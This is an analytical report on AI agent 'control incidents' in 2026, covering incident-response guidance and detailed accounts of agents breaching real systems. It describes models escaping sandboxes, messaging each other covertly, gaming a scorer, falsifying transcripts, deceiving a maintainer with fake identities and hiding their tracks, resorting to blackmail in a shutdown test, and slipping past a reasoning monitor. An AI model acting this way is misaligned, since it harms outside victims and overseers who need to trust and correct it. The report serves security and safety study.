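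BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this argument. *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (BeyondTrust, 2026) announces a product that controls AI agents' permissions.

The advice is still good for the first hour. If the bank notices the transfer at 02:20, it should revoke the token and stop the agent before anyone examines comments in a software library. The article's example is OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that someone could have seen their keys to outside AI providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder can cancel such a key, through the provider that issued it, and they may not know about the leak.

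The criticism is less convincing as an objection to the definition, because "uninstructed" refers to whether someone directed the agent, so the investigator often doesn't need to determine the agent's intent. Most of the recommended response also doesn't depend on the classification. An organisation can stop the affected agents, revoke their credentials and preserve the evidence before it knows the cause.

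The agencies recommend pausing similar agents, which is harder to justify without knowing the cause. It makes sense if a flaw in the model caused the incident, since every copy may share the flaw. If a thief used one stolen token, stopping a thousand unaffected agents would only disrupt the bank's work. A reasonable compromise would be to pause the agents with the most access first and restart them if the evidence points to theft.

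Classifying an incident too hastily can also keep others from learning about it. According to Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, OpenAI first treated an incident involving its agents as misalignment, not as a security incident, so it became known only when researchers published their findings. The article cites research by Keeper Security, which sells access-management software, and argues that companies should treat agents as privileged identities from the first day.

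A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, so the October guidance shouldn't give organisations a reason not to report it. The agencies expect organisations to meet their legal reporting duties first, after which organisations can volunteer information about what the agent did without permission and why.

### Victims outside the laboratory

The guidance also offers little to people whose systems an escaped agent attacks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so they were not the main audience for the agencies' practices. Mitiga sells security services, so it too would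 benefit if more companies prepared for such attacks.

One practice in the guidance is for developers to notify parties whose systems an agent has compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident. But this doesn't help a company that has to investigate before any developer gets in touch.

Such a company already has guidance for ordinary intrusions, and what happened to it meets the statutory definition of an intrusion. Its main disadvantage is having much less information than the developer. In one case, according to the TechRadar article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach. If the victim kept logs for a typical 90 days, it would have had six days left to save the evidence.

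The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. The article also criticises this list for omitting the identity layer, which includes access tokens and the permissions that users grant to programs. This matters at the bank because a stolen token is one of the four possible causes. Records from the system that issues and checks tokens would show where the login came from, and the agent can't rewrite them if the bank keeps them on a separate system.

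### Different causes, different repairs

A defender of the October definition can answer these criticisms by arguing that the right response after the emergency depends on the cause. If the cause was an injection, the bank should remove the planted text, block the attacker and warn other users of the library. Retraining the model to resist such text might help, but it wouldn't stop that attacker from trying something else. If the agent acted on an aim of its own, there is no attacker to block, and the provider has to find out what in the model's training produced the behaviour.

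The agencies' advice on recovery depends on this distinction. When an incident happens during training, they recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer simply penalises every attempt its monitors catch, the model may learn to avoid the monitors and keep making the attempts. Replacing a stolen token doesn't require this precaution, because no learning is involved.

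Separate categories also make records more useful. If a developer reports 20 incidents without giving causes, readers can't tell whether to worry about its filters or its training. If 15 of them were prompt injections, better filters and tighter permissions would be the obvious priority, whereas 15 uninstructed incidents would give the developer reason to examine how it trains its models.

These benefits depend on investigators getting the cause right, and they sometimes won't. The definition would work better alongside a third label for events whose cause is not yet known. Otherwise, an organisation in doubt may choose whichever category is more convenient. A developer might prefer to blame an attacker, while a bank in a dispute with its provider might prefer to blame the model.

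### Reporting rules and NIST's next steps

The White House has taken a broader approach to disclosure. Hoefer reports that in October its Super Intelligence Force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force's work covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so this process could still cover an event excluded from the definition of a control incident because an attacker directed it. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

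NIST plans to treat attacks separately from failures. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update the agency's main incident-response guide, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map sets no deadlines. A bank that found an unexplained log entry would need both parts, at least until it knew the cause.

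The voluntary definition may acquire some legal force through contracts and lawsuits. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, and the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If the bank's contract obliges the provider to report only "control incidents", the provider could argue that it doesn't have to report a prompt injection, even though the bank lost the same file.

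Legal risk may also make developers less candid. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies will probably be most reluctant to put the cause in writing, since "uninstructed" means there is no attacker to blame.

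## Experiments and incidents in which models acted without an attacker

Some of the evidence on what models do without an attacker comes from staged tests, in which researchers invent an organisation and put a model in a dilemma. The rest is newer and comes from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, each disclosed that agents had attacked real people or organisations during a test. All three had asked the agents to break into something, but nobody had asked them to attack those targets.

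### Fictional dilemmas

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model intentionally does harm to achieve a goal. The researchers wrote scenarios in which the models could succeed only by doing harm, and found that the models consistently chose harm over failure. In the shutdown scenario that Graves describes, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's later account.

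The 96% figure is so high partly because the researchers designed the trials so that the models' only alternative to blackmail was to fail. When the models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they generally preferred it, and Anthropic knew of no case of such blackmail in real use at the time. A bank would also need to know how often its agent would face a choice between blackmail and failure, which the study did not measure.

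If Anthropic is right that the model had absorbed stories about machines that resist shutdown, it may have been completing one of those stories, which is a good reason not to infer that it wants to survive. This explanation is less reassuring to security planners, because a model with a real email account could send a real threat while completing a story.

No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training behind the improvement. It also reports that training a model on scenarios like those in a test can suppress the bad behaviour there without necessarily changing it elsewhere. Later Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that looked nothing like the blackmail scenario.

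Anthropic (2026) is a July follow-up study of at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. In its four case studies, as Anthropic summarises them, models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. The study distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on motivations of its own.

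The split resembles the US agencies' distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions. Only agentic misalignment is a reason to list the model as a threat actor. The researchers were looking for misalignment under controlled conditions, so the case studies are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

### AISI's hacking exercise

Agents that AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had told them to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. It had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary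 for models with alignment training.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%). The five other models did so in none of their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

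The runs were not fully independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would have gone outside without another agent's help.

AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the task. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. That probably encouraged it to look elsewhere, but agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still went beyond the exercise. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the person never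 wanted, much as an agent told to solve a challenge started deceiving strangers.

It is less clear whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought he was a character in the exercise, it deceived him as part of that exercise, which it had wrongly extended to the outside world. The maintainer would have needed to be just as cautious in either case.

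Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation disclosed incidents on the same day. Between them, they had seen Anthropic and OpenAI models try to compromise other organisations' systems, sometimes successfully.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had much clearer limits than AISI's. In early July 2026, OpenAI tested them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions also made clear that the agent should use only one specified flaw. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation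 that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The agents got round both kinds of isolation. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, which they also used to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

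On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part in the attack. But 533 agents were active on the message board as it grew, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. An agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had found the others.

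The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

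Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. An earlier account made the conduct sound more innocent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The later investigation is consistent with the quoted claim, since destruction was not the aim.

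OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then returned to the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, a message the hesitating agent treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

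The refusals suggest that copies of one model do not always fail together. The agents had the same weights, but they had read different things and reached different points in their work, which was enough to change what some of them did. Still, the refusal rate was below 10%, too low for Hugging Face's defenders to rely on.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The first two are clearly linked to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were far more likely to look for an illegitimate way to complete a task when they had no legitimate way to do so.

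Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. An impossible task may have triggered the attack, but the model already had tendencies that another model might not have had.

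Some agents drifted from their tasks altogether. They gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from them. No operator had given them the goal of helping the group, but it grew out of the assigned goal, because the group was mostly looking for a way to pass the test.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied clearly considered tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified results. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, the falsifications are a practical reason to keep the tamper-evident records that the US agencies recommend.

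The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, one of them nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

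### Claude models that reached the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs.

Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret string. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. They had gone through safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the released versions.

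| Model | Runs | What it did | How it responded to signs of a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real, assumed that the exercise included it, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one victim's credentials | Argued that the internet was simulated, and continued |
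| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information and they had acted on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took much the same view: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

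In September, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment that revised its earlier view and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic now thinks it relied too much on what the models had written about their beliefs. It attributes their behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

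The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but did so much less often when that would have interfered with its task.

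The researchers also interrupted the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose to publish the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none of them, although there was more evidence by then that the internet was real.

In another experiment, researchers changed the evidence when the model was about to commit to its plan, then let it continue. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of replies in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the attack about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. If it had attacked only because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

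The model's belief about whether the target was real did affect its behavior. When the researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package there, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The model would therefore stop for a real victim, but only when the evidence that the victim was real was unambiguous.

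Reminders about the limits of the task lost much of their effect within three turns. A message restricting the model to the systems named in its task stopped it 90% of the time when sent immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when sent three turns earlier. If a bank tells its coding agent at the start of a job to use only its own account, that instruction may have less effect several hundred steps later.

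The internal research model had a better outcome, partly by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the point at which it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, since 0.945^12 is roughly 0.5. But if whatever kept it going through the first ten actions also kept it going through every later set, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

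A simple change to the instructions made much more difference. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that the model attacked strangers largely because it could not finish its task and had no approved way to give up.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't explain its attack. It instead assumed it had permission because it could reach the company and the name matched, and it almost never questioned this assumption. It was significantly less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

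Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in these incidents. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 did edit its earlier activity to cover its tracks, but Anthropic had not yet assessed those transcripts. A model's account of events can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation.

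### What six runs in 141,006 can show

Anthropic's first search found a break-in in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how likely a Claude model is to attack a real system when it gets the chance, mainly because most of those runs may never have offered that chance.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed, in July, that Claude could have obtained internet access. The dangerous situation was more specific, since it usually combined an open connection with a target that the model could not reach or defeat by the intended route. If, for illustration, only 60 of the runs met those conditions, six break-ins would be a rate of 10%, and the other 140,946 runs would provide no evidence of how the model behaves in that situation.

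| What the rate counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins in Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Break-ins in its wider September search | 7 in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| Mythos 5 going beyond AISI's exercise | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
| Mythos 5 taking a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulated version of its incident | Not applicable | About 80% |

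The September search covered many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking, so the rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more break-in. The models had not changed. The last two rates are far higher because the tests put the model in situations like those that had led to trouble.

The six runs are also not independent, because four of them involved the same model, exercise and victim. Counting incidents instead of runs gives a rate of about one in 47,000. Every incident occurred in tests by the same outside company, so all of them stemmed from a single misunderstanding about internet access. Correcting it would change the rate even if the models stayed the same.

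Anthropic's first scan missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. A scan for successful break-ins also provides little information about attempts that a firewall blocked. The number of runs in which a model tried to exceed its limits could be considerably higher than the number in which it succeeded.

The rate is also less useful to a bank because it comes from models that had been told to hack something and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, sensibly told its clients that the first two disclosures showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they did not establish an industry pattern.

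### Behaviour in tests and at work

Chu's agentic insider behaves well in tests and reveals its misalignment only in deployment. The incidents of 2026 show that a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in deployment. The Claude models mostly wrote that they were in a simulation, and they acted more freely then than when the evidence of a real internet became undeniable.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. This tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the production version of ChatGPT. The result is encouraging for ordinary customers, but it also means that a security assessment needs to cover the instructions and software as well as the model, because the same weights can be far riskier inside a developer's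 laboratory than in a customer's chat window.

In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, against about 80% for Mythos 5. The results are hard to interpret because the newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might stop if the victims were real. They might also have learned to state that the victims are not real, as Mythos 5 did when they were real.

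Testers cannot easily settle this, because an exercise on the real internet puts strangers at risk, as AISI discovered, and a sealed one gives the model good reason to believe that nobody can be hurt. Asking the model is also unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. This modest difference suggests that the model's answers depend partly on who it expects to read them.

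Tools that read a model's internal activity are another way to investigate, though still a rough one. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, one such tool indicated that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations. Anthropic's usual pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

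### Which cases support calling the model an actor

A misconfiguration gave the Claude models internet access, but it explains very little of what they did with it. They could have reported the fault over the same connection and stopped. The prompts for AISI's agents and OpenAI's impossible tasks likewise made misconduct more likely but did not dictate what form it took. Even when the people running a system make a mistake in setting it up, they still need to know which models misbehaved.

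A mistaken belief about being in a simulation explains reasonably well the conduct of the internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and eventually stopped. It explains only part of Mythos 5's conduct and none of Opus 4.7's. It hardly fits the Hugging Face agents, whose reasoning mentioned a real outside company and described the attack as unauthorised.

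Over-eager pursuit of a task fits almost everything that happened outside the studies with fictional scenarios. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they used other people's systems, and in AISI's case other people, to try to pass it. This can still be misalignment under Pistillo and colleagues' definition, because no developer intended a model to value a score that highly. But passing a test is a much less ambitious aim than survival or power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents. The Hugging Face agents that set aside their own tasks for the group are the clearest candidates for having an independent aim, but even they were mostly helping other agents cheat.

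Nobody has traced any of these tendencies to a definite cause. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

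A security planner can decide whether to list the model as a threat actor without those answers. The strongest case for calling a model an actor is that the Hugging Face agents adapted to defences, as adversaries do. OpenAI closed one of their routes out and rebuilt the store they had been using for messages, which erased the messages. Within days of the restart, agents had found another way to communicate and another way out.

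AISI's Mythos 5 agent is the next strongest case, because it changed its approach when a person became suspicious. The Mythos 5 run at Anthropic also supports the label "threat actor", since the model got past a series of obstacles to publish its package and yielded only to an unambiguous statement. The evidence from Opus 4.7 and the internal research model is weaker. Both did what an intruder does, but a list of permitted targets might well have stopped Opus 4.7, and the internal research model would probably have stopped if it had been given an approved way to give up.

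The blackmail study adds the least evidence, despite having the highest percentage. It involved no real victim and no defence to overcome, and its design excluded every harmless option. In 2025 it was a good reason to look for such conduct in real systems, but the Hugging Face records now give planners better evidence for listing the model as a possible threat actor.
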